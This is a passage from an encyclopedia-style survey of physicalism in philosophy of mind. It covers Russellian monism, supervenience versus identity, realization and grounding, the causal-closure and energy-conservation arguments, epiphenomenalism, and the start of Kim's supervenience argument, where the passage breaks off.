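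Chalmers holds that no structural description, however complete, entails that anyone has an experience. On that view, the definition makes dualism easier to defend, as he acknowledges. A materialist can accept the definition only by arguing that experience is a matter of structure or causal role, or that structure guarantees experience even though reasoning alone cannot show that it does.

### Russellian monism

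If physicists describe only what mass does, they leave open what mass is. A ball's roundness explains its tendency to roll and is more than that tendency. Mass makes things hard to accelerate and makes them attract each other, but physicists don't describe any further property that explains this behavior. Russell held a view of this kind in the 1920s.

Russellian monists propose that the missing properties account for consciousness. As Alter and Coleman explain it, these "inscrutables" are intrinsic properties that underlie the dispositions fundamental physics describes, and they also constitute conscious experience. When the woman in the kitchen feels hungry, physicists could in principle describe everything the particles in her brain do, but her feeling would consist in the underlying nature of those particles, arranged as they are. On the panpsychist version, the inscrutables are very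 simple experiences. On other versions they are not experiences, but the right arrangement of them amounts to one.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is materialism, largely because they disagree about what "physical" means. If physical properties are only those that physical theory describes, the inscrutables are not physical. There could then be a world where particles behave exactly as ours do but have different inscrutables, and where the woman's double feels something else or nothing at all. The mental would not supervene on the physical. But if physical properties include all the properties of rocks and their parts, the inscrutables are physical. A physical duplicate of our world must then share them, so the woman's double must be hungry too. Both readings allow the same possible worlds and differ only in which ones count as physical duplicates of ours.

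The dispute is therefore only partly about words. Alter and Coleman describe a materialist variety, on which the inscrutables are physical properties. Chalmers notes that people have classed such views as materialist, neutral or idealist. If the inscrutables are experiences, the view is a rival of materialism under Wilson's condition. If they are not, it is much closer to what materialists have usually believed, though it still includes a part of nature that physicists do not describe.

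The panpsychist version faces the combination problem. William James gave an early statement of it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody thinks of the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together. Similarly, if every electron in the woman's brain had a simple experience, it is hard to see why there should also be one person who feels hungry and sees red, rather than just a vast number of tiny subjects. It is also hard to see how so many kinds of experience, such as tastes, colours and pains, could come from the few kinds of fundamental property that physicists recognise.

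Panpsychists can say that the small experiences necessitate the large one in a way we don't understand, but materialists can say the same about neurons. Panpsychists can also add laws under which small experiences combine. But unless those laws hold in every possible world, the particles and their experiences don't fix the woman's hunger by themselves, and the view loses much of its advantage over dualism. If the inscrutables are not experiences, there are no tiny subjects to combine, but the monist then has to explain how properties without any feeling add up to hunger. Materialists already have a similar difficulty with the brain.

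## Identity, realization and grounding as stronger ties than supervenience

Nearly all philosophers think materialism requires the woman's hunger to supervene on physical properties with metaphysical necessity. Many doubt that this is enough, even setting aside disputes about which properties are physical, because her hunger might supervene on the physical facts and still be something extra. They have looked for a closer tie between mind and body, mainly proposing that hunger is identical to a physical state, that a physical state realizes it, or that physical facts ground it.

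### Why supervenience may be too weak

Necessary truths supervene on anything. Karen Bennett's 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether someone called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. The sum can't differ without a difference in Sara's clothes, because the sum can't differ at all, but her clothes don't determine arithmetic. Amanda Bryant's handbook chapter *Physicalism* (2020) describes a more worrying case, from Montero and Brown. A God who exists in every possible world would also supervene on the physical, so a definition of materialism in terms of supervenience would allow an immaterial being of the kind it was meant to exclude.

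In Kit Fine's 1994 example, any world that contains Socrates, who might not have existed, also contains the set whose only member is Socrates. Facts about the set therefore supervene on facts about the man, but a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. A materialist can avoid examples like this by making no claims about numbers, sets or necessary beings, but that doesn't help with hunger, which is neither abstract nor necessary.

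Supervenience also leaves open why mental differences always come with physical differences. Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that supervenience is usually uninteresting by itself, and that "what is interesting is the reason why it holds". Jaegwon Kim made a similar complaint. Hunger might supervene on the brain because the brain realizes it, or because hunger is a non-physical power that emerges whenever matter is arranged in the right way. The second explanation is a form of dualism.

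In 1993 Terence Horgan proposed that materialists need *superdupervenience*, supervenience that they can explain in terms they accept. He called explaining it this way a "daunting task". Michael Lynch and Joshua Glasgow argued in 2003 that the task is impossible, in part because any link between the mental and the physical must itself be acceptable to a materialist, so it needs explaining too. Grounding theorists later faced the same problem.

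*Necessitation dualism* is a counterexample to the supervenience definition of materialism. Necessitation dualists think that the feeling of hunger is wholly distinct from anything physical, but that it accompanies certain brain states in every possible world. Any physical duplicate of our world would then contain the woman's hunger. The supervenience definition therefore counts this view as materialism, although necessitation dualists believe that the brain state and the feeling are two distinct things.

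Melnyk (2015), in *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism*, argues that necessitation is not enough, using three cases about a neural state and a pain:

1. By a basic law of nature, which nothing deeper explains, the neural state brings about the pain a moment later. The pain is plainly something over and above the neural state.
2. Everything is the same except that the pain occurs at the same time as the neural state. It would be strange if removing the delay turned the pain into nothing extra.
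3. Everything is the same as in case 2 except that the connection holds in every possible world, not just in worlds with our laws. Melnyk sees no reason why this should matter, so the pain is still something extra.

The most doubtful step is the one from case 2 to case 3. God could have created the neural state without the pain in case 2, but not in case 3. Someone who thinks "nothing over and above" means only that God has nothing more to do once the neural state exists will say that the pain in case 3, unlike in case 2, is nothing over and above the neural state. Melnyk can reply that the necessity in case 3 has no explanation, whereas materialists usually think the neural state guarantees the pain because of what pain is.

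### The reply from Hume's dictum

Defenders of supervenience can also deny that case 3, necessitation dualism, is possible. According to Hume's dictum, there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If the neural state and the hunger were distinct, some possible world would therefore contain the first without the second. Necessitation dualism is the view that they are distinct but no such world exists. If the dictum is true, this view is incoherent and supervenience is enough for materialism.

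The dictum is controversial. Shoemaker's view that a property could not obey different laws implies that causes necessitate effects distinct from them. Jessica Wilson argued in 2005 that on such a view a dualist's emergent mental properties could supervene on the physical with metaphysical necessity. Howell (2009), in *Emergentism and supervenience physicalism*, replies with a dilemma. If charge by its nature produces hunger in certain arrangements, then it has the seeds of mentality in it and isn't really physical. If it doesn't, the laws by which hunger emerges are not necessary. The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because something can have the power to produce a mental state without being even slightly mental, as when food poisoning produces despair.

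The word "distinct" causes more trouble. If it means "not identical", the dictum refutes non-reductive materialism along with necessitation dualism, since both hold that physical properties necessitate hunger without being identical to it. If it means "something over and above", the dictum relies on the notion that supervenience was meant to clarify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by far the most common response is to concede that supervenience is too weak and look for something stronger.

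### Identity

U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959 proposed that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. They thought scientists could discover that "sensation" and "brain process" refer to the same thing, even though the two terms differ in meaning.

*Type identity* is a claim about properties, for example, simplifying a great deal, that being hungry is having active AgRP neurons, the cells in the hypothalamus that drive mice to eat. If this is true, there is nothing left to explain about why hunger accompanies the activity of those cells, just as nobody asks why lightning accompanies an electrical discharge. Identity also rules out necessitation dualism, which holds that mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that necessitate them.

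*Token identity* is a claim about particular things and events. On this view, the woman's present episode of hunger is identical to some physical event in her, although other episodes of hunger may be physical events of different kinds. Similarly, every coin and banknote is a physical object, but there is no physical property that all money shares. Davidson combined token identity with supervenience.

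Token identity is too weak to state materialism, because a property dualist can accept it. The woman's hunger could be a neural event that also has a non-physical property, the way it feels. Token identity may also be too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which doesn't seem to be identical to any physical object, not even its building. A materialist can still accept that the court exists.

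Type identity is clearly strong enough, but the usual objection is that it is too strong. Hilary Putnam used hunger to make the point in 1967:

1. If hunger is identical to a certain brain property, everything that is hungry has that property.
2. Octopuses get hungry.
3. Octopuses don't have that brain property.
4. So hunger is not identical to it.

This is the argument from multiple realization. An octopus has no hypothalamus, so it seems to be a counterexample to the claim about AgRP neurons. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to most sciences outside physics. Economists have laws about money, but a physical description of everything that counts as paying someone would be an enormous list of unrelated processes, and no law of physics would cover that list. He expected the same to be true of psychological laws.

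Kim replied in 1992 by comparing pain with jade. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn little about nephrite by testing only jadeite. If hunger were as physically varied as Fodor supposed, it wouldn't be a single scientific kind either. On Kim's view, we should speak instead of human hunger and octopus hunger, each identical to its own physical state. This saves identity, but the woman and the octopus would then share no single property of being hungry, which is hard to accept if their hunger feels the same.

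Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), question whether multiple realization is as common as its defenders assume. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not realize being a corkscrew in two ways, because colour makes no difference to how they pull corks. A corkscrew with levers and one pulled by hand are better candidates for multiple realization. To show that hunger has several realizations, one must show that two creatures are in the same psychological state and that their nervous systems realize it in relevantly different ways. Often one of these claims is doubtful. Mice and humans both have AgRP neurons, so they may not realize hunger differently, and an octopus may be in a state that resembles our hunger only roughly.

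Polger and Shapiro seem right that whether mental properties are identical to neural ones is partly a scientific question. But if hunger is identical to a neural property, no possible creature could be hungry without that property, so a single conceivable robot or Martian that was hungry without it would refute the identity. The identity theorist can ask how anyone knows that such a creature would be hungry, and the objector does not have a very good answer.

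### Realization by playing a role

Non-reductive materialists usually say that physical states *realize* mental states. This allows one mental state to occur in many kinds of body, but it is hard to say what realization is. Melnyk's answer relies on the idea of a role. Suppose that the role of hunger is to result from a shortage of energy and to make a creature seek food and find it rewarding. The activity *p* of the woman's AgRP neurons realizes her hunger *m* if and only if:

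1. being hungry just is being in some state or other that plays this role;
2. given the laws of physics and the physical circumstances, states of *p*'s kind play the role;
3. those laws and circumstances obtain;
4. the hunger whose existence follows from the first three conditions is *m*, the woman's own.

The circumstances matter because the same cells firing in a dish would not make anything seek food. Melnyk adds the fourth condition because the others guarantee only that someone is hungry. He thinks the first condition is a discovery about hunger, like the discovery that water is H₂O, so one could not learn it from the meaning of the word "hunger".

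This account explains why supervenience holds. If being hungry is just having some state that plays the hunger role, and the physical facts and laws settle that the woman has such a state, then they also settle that she is hungry. The octopus can be hungry too, by having a quite different state that plays the same role. Melnyk's definition also excludes necessitation dualism, which treats the feeling of hunger as something further that accompanies such a state.

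The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem about the properties that define the role. Finding food rewarding, for example, is a mental property. If we identify it with a physical property, the octopus may not have that property, and the multiple-realization objection applies again. If something physical realizes it instead, it has its own role, defined by further properties that raise the same problem. A materialist can reply by defining all the mental states together, in terms of their relations to one another and to what goes into and comes out of the body. That deals with the mental terms, but the problem also arises for eating, which an octopus and a woman do in physically different ways.

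Dualists will reject the first condition. In *Grounding physicalism and "Moorean" connections*, Moran discusses the idea that the whole essence of a phenomenal property is what it is like to have it. On this view, hunger is essentially the way it feels, whatever it makes anyone do. If so, Melnyk's definition may explain the woman's search for food, but not the feeling of hunger. Realization seems to work very well for the parts of the mind we already understand in terms of what they do.

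### Realization by sharing powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson define realization by causal powers instead. A property *F* realizes a property *G* if the powers that *G* gives its bearers are a subset of those that *F* gives them. Suppose the woman's neural state gives her the powers to seek food, to enjoy it, and to produce a certain pattern in a brain scanner. Hunger gives her only the first two. An octopus in a different state might have those two powers and a third that she lacks.

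Hunger is then not identical to the neural state, because it has fewer powers. But it seems to be nothing over and above that state, because it adds no powers to those the state already has. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), Wilson describes higher-level things that depend on physical ones but are still partly autonomous. The definition may also answer the exclusion problem, the worry that physical causes leave no effects for mental causes to produce.

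Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, argues that a realizing property always has every power of the property it realizes. Suppose a neural state realizes hunger, and hunger gives people the power to seek food. Then, as a matter of law, everyone in that state is hungry, and everyone who is hungry has that power. So, as a matter of law, everyone in that state has the power. Baysan thinks that for a property to have a power is just for everything with that property to have the power as a matter of law. The neural state therefore has the power to seek food, and the same reasoning applies to every other power that hunger has.

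The argument needs only laws of nature, which Baysan considers an advantage. But a dualist who thinks that brain states produce hunger by law, and that hunger then affects behaviour, can make the same argument. On Baysan's way of assigning powers, the dualist's hunger would also have a subset of the neural state's powers. So the subset condition does not separate materialists from dualists unless we count powers more strictly. Baysan agrees that the condition is not sufficient for realization, but for a different reason. Being red and round has all the powers of being red but does not realize being red.

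Carl Gillett rejects the first step because he thinks realization relates the properties of parts to the properties of wholes. Hunger is a property of the woman, whereas firing is a property of her neurons, and a whole has different powers from its parts. Baysan can reply that the relevant physical property is the woman's own property of containing neurons that fire in that way.

Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, asks why some subsets of a physical state's powers go with a higher-level property and others don't. The definition doesn't explain why there is a property for seeking and enjoying food but none for enjoying food and affecting a scanner. Feeling also remains a problem. If there is more to a property than its powers, two properties might stand in the subset relation and still have quite different natures. Shoemaker thinks that properties are closely tied to their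 powers, but a dualist who believes that zombies are possible will say that a list of powers leaves out the feeling of hunger.

### Grounding

Since about 2009 philosophers have increasingly used grounding to describe how facts are related. One fact grounds another if the second obtains in virtue of the first. A ball is red in virtue of being scarlet, and the set containing Socrates exists in virtue of Socrates' existence. Sider's *Ground grounded* explains that a merely necessary link between levels of reality may have nothing to do with the things it links, so philosophers needed a link that is metaphysical but not defined by necessity.

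Most grounding theorists hold that nothing grounds itself and that no two facts ground each other, whereas supervenience has neither restriction. Sara's T-shirt doesn't ground arithmetic, either, since 2 + 2 does not equal 4 in virtue of what she is wearing. Jonathan Schaffer (2009), Gideon Rosen (2010) and Shamik Dasgupta (2014) all suggested stating materialism in terms of grounding, although the Blog of the APA's *Grounding physicalism and the explanatory gap* (2018) notes that such suggestions typically came in passing. On this view, every fact is either physical or grounded in physical facts, so the woman is hungry in virtue of what her neurons and the rest of her body are doing.

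Bennett reports that philosophers now widely agree that supervenience doesn't fully capture determination and are more likely to appeal to grounding. Most still think that every genuine kind of determination brings supervenience with it.

Rosen describes a materialist who thinks that the nature of pain is exhausted by how it feels, but that people are in pain in virtue of their neurons firing. He distinguishes this materialist from a dualist, who thinks the neurons merely cause the pain according to laws that could have been different. If this position is coherent, grounding, unlike identity and realization, seems to let a materialist agree with a dualist about what pain is and disagree only about what it depends on.

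Moran raises a difficulty for the claim that physical facts ground mental facts. A scarlet ball is red because of what it is to be scarlet and to be red, and it's plausible that all grounding works this way. But if hunger is by nature just a feeling, and the neural state is by nature just some cells firing, nothing in either nature connects them. Moran answers that grounding laws can connect the two. These laws look a lot like the psychophysical laws in Chalmers's dualism, except that materialists need them to hold in every possible world. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is deep.

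### Whether grounding explains enough

Wilson (2014) objected that grounding claims leave the important questions open. Someone who is told that the woman's hunger is grounded in her brain still doesn't know whether hunger is identical to a brain state, whether it makes her do anything, or even whether it really exists. To find out, one has to ask whether the relation is identity, realization or something else, and Wilson thinks these specific relations make a general grounding relation unnecessary. Kortabarria (2022), in *A Defense on the Usefulness of 'Big-G' Grounding*, discusses two replies, that grounding may capture what the specific relations have in common and that we may need it to say which of two related things is more fundamental. Neither reply explains how hunger depends on the brain, which is what Wilson was asking.

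Melnyk objects to the claim that grounding is *primitive*, meaning that it cannot be defined in other terms. Only things with a height can be taller than something, because of what the relation is, but a primitive relation has no inner nature to restrict what it can relate. So, for all we know, a physical fact could ground a fact about a ghost, and being grounded in the physical would not guarantee that a fact is nothing over and above the physical. A grounding theorist could stipulate this guarantee, but Melnyk thinks the stipulation conflicts with the claim that grounding is primitive.

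He also doubts that there could be evidence for grounding. The woman's neural state and her hunger would have the same effects whether the neural state grounds the hunger or produces it by law. The grounding hypothesis would be simpler only if it meant that hunger was nothing in addition to the neural state, which is the point in question.

### What grounds the grounding facts

Let P be the physical fact about the woman's body that grounds H, the fact that she is hungry. It is then also a fact that P grounds H. This third fact is about hunger, so it doesn't seem to be physical. If all non-physical facts must have physical grounds, something physical has to ground it, and the fact that it does so will also be about hunger and need a physical ground in turn. Grounding theorists have proposed several responses to this regress.

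Bennett and Louis deRosset hold that P itself grounds the fact that P grounds H, and every later fact in the infinite series. They consider the regress harmless because every fact in it has a ground. Dasgupta says facts of this kind are "autonomous", meaning the question of what grounds them doesn't arise, just as the question of what caused 2 + 2 to equal 4 doesn't. Raven (2024), in *What physicalism could be*, finds both answers obscure and tries to combine their advantages.

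Raven notes that a man called Axl is always either singing or not singing, but that at any moment this fact depends on what he is doing, whereas the fact that he is identical to himself does not depend on anything he does. Raven calls facts of the first kind circumstantial and restricts materialism to the claim that no circumstantial fact is ultimately non-physical.

Raven then divides the fact that P grounds H into two components. The first is that P and H both obtain, which a materialist can accept because P is physical and H has a physical ground. The second is a potential connection, that P would ground H if both obtained. This would be true even if the woman had never been born, so it does not seem to depend on the circumstances, and materialism, as Raven restricts it, doesn't apply to it. He still has to show that the potential connection has no grounds that are both circumstantial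 and non-physical.

The proposal gives materialists a consistent way to use grounding, but a necessitation dualist could make the same move, since her necessary links between brain states and feelings do not depend on the circumstances either. She differs from Raven's materialist only in denying that the brain state *grounds* the feeling, and if Melnyk is right about primitive relations, it is unclear what she is denying.

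Identity theorists avoid this problem because they hold that the mental state and the physical state are the same state, so there is no connection between them to explain. Melnyk argues that realization avoids it too. The second and third of his conditions are physical, and the other two are identities, which are necessary and need no further ground. But a materialist who relies on realization has to defend the claim that being hungry is nothing more than being in a state that plays a certain role.

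## The causal argument for materialism and the problem of mental causes

The argument philosophers most often give for materialism starts from the effects of mental events. Suppose there is a loaf of bread beside the tomato, and the woman in the kitchen reaches for the bread because she is hungry. Her hunger seems to make her hand move, but the movement also has physical causes. The muscle fibres in her arm contract because of electrochemical activity in her nerves, which results from earlier activity in her motor cortex. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, one could in principle explain a whole sequence like this without mentioning anything outside physics. It is then hard to see what her hunger contributes, unless it is one of the physical causes.

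David Papineau has given the best-known version of the argument. Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. *Closure:* All physical events have complete physical causes, which either suffice for those events or fully fix their chances.
2. *Mental effects:* All mental events have physical effects.
3. *No double causing:* The physical effects of mental causes are not all overdetermined.
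4. So mental events are identical with physical events.

An event is overdetermined if it has two separate causes, each enough on its own. By closure, some physical state of the woman and her surroundings is enough to move her hand. Her hunger moves it too. If the hunger were separate from that state, the movement would be overdetermined, so the hunger must be that physical state or part of it.

The premise that not all effects of mental events are overdetermined is, strictly, too weak to show that every mental event is physical. If that is all we assume, hunger could be physical while pain is a non-physical second cause of whatever it affects. To cover every mental event, the materialist needs to claim either that overdetermination never happens or that it would be arbitrary to treat pain differently from hunger.

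### Identity or only supervenience

The conclusion also depends on how one states the exclusion principle, the rule against unacceptable doubling of causes. Papineau's argument rules out any second cause that is not identical with the physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a more permissive rule, that if one event causes an effect, any other cause of that effect supervenes on the first. This implies only that the woman's hunger supervenes on a physical event, which a non-reductive materialist can accept.

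Even this version of the rule has to specify how strong the supervenience must be. In Chalmers's dualism, hunger supervenes on the brain by natural law, so a rule that allows lawful supervenience would not count against his view.

| Second causes that the principle forbids | What follows about hunger |
|---|---|
| Those not identical with the physical cause | It is identical with a physical event |
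| Those that do not supervene with metaphysical necessity | It supervenes with metaphysical necessity |
| Those that do not supervene even by law | It supervenes at least by law, as Chalmers agrees |

An example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke suggests that a lawful link between two causes isn't enough to stop each from being sufficient for the same effect. You press a button that lights a bonfire electrically, and your pressing it also signals me to put a match to the bonfire at the same moment. I would not have used the match if you had not pressed the button, yet the fire still has two sufficient causes. Similarly, even if a law ensures that hunger always accompanies a certain brain state, the hunger could still be a second cause of an effect that the brain state is sufficient to produce.

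The conclusion of the identity version depends on what an event is. Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, follows Jaegwon Kim in holding that an event is a thing's having a property at a time. On this view, if the woman's being hungry is the same event as her being in a certain neural state, then hunger and that neural state are the same property, and property dualism is false. On Davidson's view, one event can have both mental and physical properties, so the argument establishes only token identity, which a property dualist can accept.

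### How strong closure has to be

Closure does not imply that everything is physical, since it allows for ghosts that never affect matter. The dualist E. J. Lowe argued in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000) that materialists have trouble finding a version of closure that is neither too strong nor too weak.

The premise that no physical event has a non-physical cause is too strong. A dualist who thinks that non-physical hunger moves hands has no reason to grant it. Together with the claim that mental events have physical effects, it also immediately implies that mental events are physical, so the premise about double causing is unnecessary. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, adds that physics by itself cannot rule out a second cause for the effects it explains.

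The principle "Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause" is too weak to rule out dualism. Suppose that a brain state occurs 100 milliseconds before the woman's hand moves. Ten milliseconds later it produces a non-physical hunger, which then moves the hand. Causes of causes are causes, so the brain state is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, as the principle requires. The movement is not overdetermined, because the brain state causes it through the hunger.

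The obvious repair is to require a sufficient physical cause at every time when the event has any cause at all, including the moment of the hunger. Lowe objects that the brain state might cause the hunger at the same instant and produce the movement partly through it. He also objects that the repaired principle requires a physical cause at each of the infinitely many instants before the movement, which goes beyond any possible evidence. The second objection seems weak, because scientists routinely assume that a physical process continues between measurements.

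Lowe proposes that mental events explain why separate neural processes come together. Suppose a man walks past a house just as the wind dislodges a slate, which kills him. His death is a coincidence, because the chain of causes that brought him there was independent of the one that brought down the slate. It would not have been a coincidence if a jealous neighbour had set a tripwire to bring down the slate. Lowe suggests that the many neural chains that lead to a bodily movement may look independent to a physiologist, although a mental event links them. The physiologist would then correctly identify physical causes of the movement, including sufficient ones, and still miss the reason the chains converged. The proposal is partly testable, since it would count against it if physiologists could always trace the chains back to a common physical source that explains the convergence.

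Closure does not require determinism. If quantum events are partly random, materialists can say that earlier physical circumstances fix the chances of every physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) argues that this is enough, because a separate mental cause would have to change those chances to make any difference.

### The evidence from physiology

Vicente points out that closure isn't a law in any physics textbook, so its supporters have to infer it from something else. Papineau infers it mainly from the study of living bodies, and he thinks it became credible only in the twentieth century. Gibb distinguishes two arguments in Papineau's work. The first is that forces that once looked special have repeatedly turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces. The second is that physiologists should have seen signs of special mental forces by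 now if there were any, and they have not.

Failing to find something is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Montero and Papineau say that never having seen bats in your cellar means little if you have only been there in the daytime. They also give the example of a man who looks for his keys under a street light because the alley where he dropped them is too dark. Physiological methods might likewise be unable to detect mental forces, but Montero and Papineau reply that no other method has detected any either. First-person experience may reveal that hunger makes us act, but it doesn't show that the hunger is non-physical.

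J. Brian Pitts, a philosopher of physics, objects that much of this evidence comes from the wrong parts of the body. In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* he notes that Descartes would have expected stomachs and elbows to obey ordinary physics, because Descartes thought that life was mechanical and only the mind was different. Experiments that refuted vital forces therefore hardly count against a soul that acts only on the brain. This is a fair criticism of arguments from physiology in general, but it is less damaging to Papineau, who stresses the electrochemical workings of neurons in *The Problem of Consciousness*. Nobody, however, has accounted for every firing in a living brain, which takes more than explaining how a neuron fires. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield has also asked how anyone knows that a mind's effects on a brain would be large enough to measure.

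So closure is an extrapolation from the cases that scientists have studied closely. Nancy Cartwright distrusts such extrapolations. Nobody can use Newton's laws to predict where a dollar bill dropped from a window will land, and she concludes that we have no good reason to think that they govern the bill. Most people would say instead that we don't know enough about the air currents. A materialist has to explain our failures to predict what the brain does in the same way, and the success of physiology makes that explanation reasonable but not certain.

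### Does energy conservation prove closure?

Many philosophers have hoped for a quicker route. A non-physical mind that moved matter would seem to need energy from nowhere. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the argument in a form that avoids questions about the energy of the whole universe:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
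2. Energy is conserved in brains.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

A brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, so "conserved" cannot mean "constant". It means that any change in the energy inside a region equals the net flow of energy through the region's boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to counting the people in a room when nobody is born or dies there. The number changes only when someone goes through a door. At a single point the law is

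∂ρ/∂*t* + ∇·**J** = 0,

where ρ is the density of energy, **J** is its flow, and ∇·**J** measures how fast energy is leaving the point.

Papineau does not think that conservation alone proves closure, because there could be mental forces that store energy and release it later, as gravity does when someone lifts a stone and drops it. Many scientists once believed something like this, but Papineau uses physiology to argue that there are no such forces. Gibb argues that even if he is right, closure follows only if we also assume that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some, and that a non-physical thing can affect a physical system only by changing or redistributing energy or momentum.

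C. D. Broad rejected the assumption about redistribution, suggesting in 1925 that the mind prompts transfers of energy between physical things without adding any. Cucu and Pitts reply that conservation of energy is local. Energy cannot disappear in Cambridge and reappear in Liechtenstein, even if the total stays the same, and a mind that made energy disappear from one neuron and reappear in a separate one would break the law too.

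They also argue that conservation depends on symmetry. Take a single particle of mass *m* and velocity *v*, with potential energy *V* that can vary with position *x* and time *t*. Its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + *V*(*x*, *t*).

The force on the particle is −∂*V*/∂*x*, which equals *m* times its acceleration *a*. Its energy therefore changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*ma* + ∂*V*/∂*x*) + ∂*V*/∂*t* = ∂*V*/∂*t*.

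The bracket is zero, so the particle's energy stays constant exactly when the potential does not itself change with time. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a general theorem connecting symmetries to conservation laws, and its converse. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved, and if they are the same at all places, momentum is conserved. But the woman's mind acts on her arm this afternoon and did not act on Mars a century ago. An outside influence that varies with time and place in this way breaks the symmetries, so one should expect energy and momentum not to be conserved where it acts.

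Pitts therefore accepts that interaction between mind and brain would violate conservation, but denies that this is an objection, because conservation holds where nothing outside the physical system acts on it. Anyone who assumes that it holds in the brain is assuming that no mind acts there, which the dualist denies. He agrees that conservation everywhere would almost entail closure, but he thinks only a study of the brain could show that it holds everywhere.

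His argument treats the mind as an influence from outside. Suppose instead that a special force depended only on how the particles in a brain were arranged, according to a law that was the same at all places and times. Because the law would not single out any time, the total energy could still be conserved, though perhaps not at every point. Papineau's mental forces might be like this. Either way, the energy argument relies on evidence about brains.

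### Causing by preventing

Gibb rejects the other assumption, that a non-physical thing can make a difference only by altering or moving energy and momentum. Her model uses double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented an effect. In the usual example, an enemy plane would have shot down a bomber on its way to a target, but an escorting fighter shoots down the enemy plane first, and the bomber destroys the target. The fighter makes a difference to the target's destruction without passing any energy to the target. Gibb thinks mental events similarly enable physical events to cause bodily movements, but do not cause the movements themselves.

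Tiehen uses the same structure to argue that no set of physical truths entails closure. The example is a world physically just like ours, with the same physical laws, in which a cue ball knocks the 8-ball into a pocket. This world also contains a non-physical substance, ectoplasm, which would have stopped the ball, and a second one, "prevectoplasm", which always prevents the ectoplasm from acting. The ball would not have reached the pocket without the prevectoplasm. If this kind of dependence is enough for causation, then a physical event has a non-physical cause even though nothing has broken a physical law.

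Some philosophers deny that preventing a preventer counts as causing. Others follow Bertrand Russell, who argued that there is no causation in fundamental physics, which would make it hard to learn about causes from physics. Papineau responds to worries about causation by restating closure in terms of physical law, as the claim that earlier physical conditions determine every physical event or its chance. This claim can be true in Tiehen's world, where the ball moves just as our physical laws require. But the prevectoplasm still makes a difference there, so the restated claim does not rule out every non-physical influence.

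The story is far-fetched as a claim about human beings, because it requires something non-physical that is always about to interfere with the woman's arm and something else that always stops it. The example shows that physics doesn't logically entail closure, but the inductive support for closure was never supposed to amount to entailment.

### Could hunger do nothing?

A dualist can accept causal closure by denying that mental states have physical effects. Epiphenomenalists think that the woman's neural state both produces her feeling of hunger and moves her hand, and that the feeling plays no part in moving it. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which does not help drive the locomotive.

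It is hard to believe that the feeling of hunger never makes anyone eat. If epiphenomenalism is true, the woman's feeling also contributes nothing to the sounds she makes when she says "I'm starving", which have physical causes. It is then unclear why her words give us any reason to think that she feels hungry. Papineau adds that the view is arguably self-defeating, because experience would have no influence on what epiphenomenalists believe and write about it.

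Epiphenomenalists answer that one thing can be evidence for another without being its effect. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but the storm does not make it fall, since low air pressure causes both. Likewise, if a neural state produces a person's words and a law connects that state with a feeling, the words are a reliable sign of the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simple theory that evidence must be an effect of what it is evidence for has serious counterexamples, but the matter is far from settled.

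But the barometer reply depends on knowing there is such a law. We can check for storms without a barometer, but we can check another person's feelings only through what that person does. Each of us would have to start from our own case, and our beliefs about our own feelings would not be effects of those feelings either. Chalmers thinks we know our experiences directly, by having them, not through their effects. If he is right, the view is not self-defeating, but it still implies that the woman would have said the same words, for the same physical reasons, if she had felt nothing.

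*Naturalism* raises the simpler objection that epiphenomenalism requires a kind of effect that never causes anything, and that there is no other example of one in nature. This makes epiphenomenalism unattractive but doesn't refute it.

Property dualists who reject epiphenomenalism face the same difficulty about causal closure as Descartes. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, Pitts gives the example of someone who eats a second helping of pizza because it tastes delicious. If the taste makes the body do anything it would not have done anyway, the difficulty arises whether the taste belongs to a soul or is a non-physical property of a brain.

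### Firing squads

The remaining way out is to accept that bodily movements have two full causes, one mental and one physical. Overdetermination does happen, as when two soldiers in a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. But it seems incredible that it happens every time someone eats, speaks or scratches an itch.

The repeated coincidence would be incredible in the soldiers' case because they act independently. A dualist who believes in psychophysical laws can say that hunger is no coincidence, since the laws guarantee that it accompanies the neural state. A few philosophers, including D. H. Mellor and Thomas Kroedel, have defended such views. Peacocke's bonfire example shows that the movement would still have two sufficient causes, but not that this is impossible.

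Vicente rejects such views on the grounds that nature would not double causes and laws unnecessarily. This is a reason to prefer the simpler theory, so the causal argument relies on parsimony as well as on the evidence for closure.

### Kim's argument against non-reductive materialism

Kim turned the same principles on materialists who think that hunger supervenes on a physical state but is not identical with it. He developed the supervenience argument over many years, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose that the woman's hunger causes her to think of bread. With small simplifications, the argument runs:

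1. Hunger, *M*, causes a thought of bread, *M*\*.
2. *M*\* has a physical base, *P*\*, which guarantees that the thought occurs.
3. So *M* can bring about *M*\* only by bringing about *P*\*.
4. *M* also has a physical base, *P*, and by closure *P* is a sufficient cause of *P*\*.
5. *M* is not identical with *P*.
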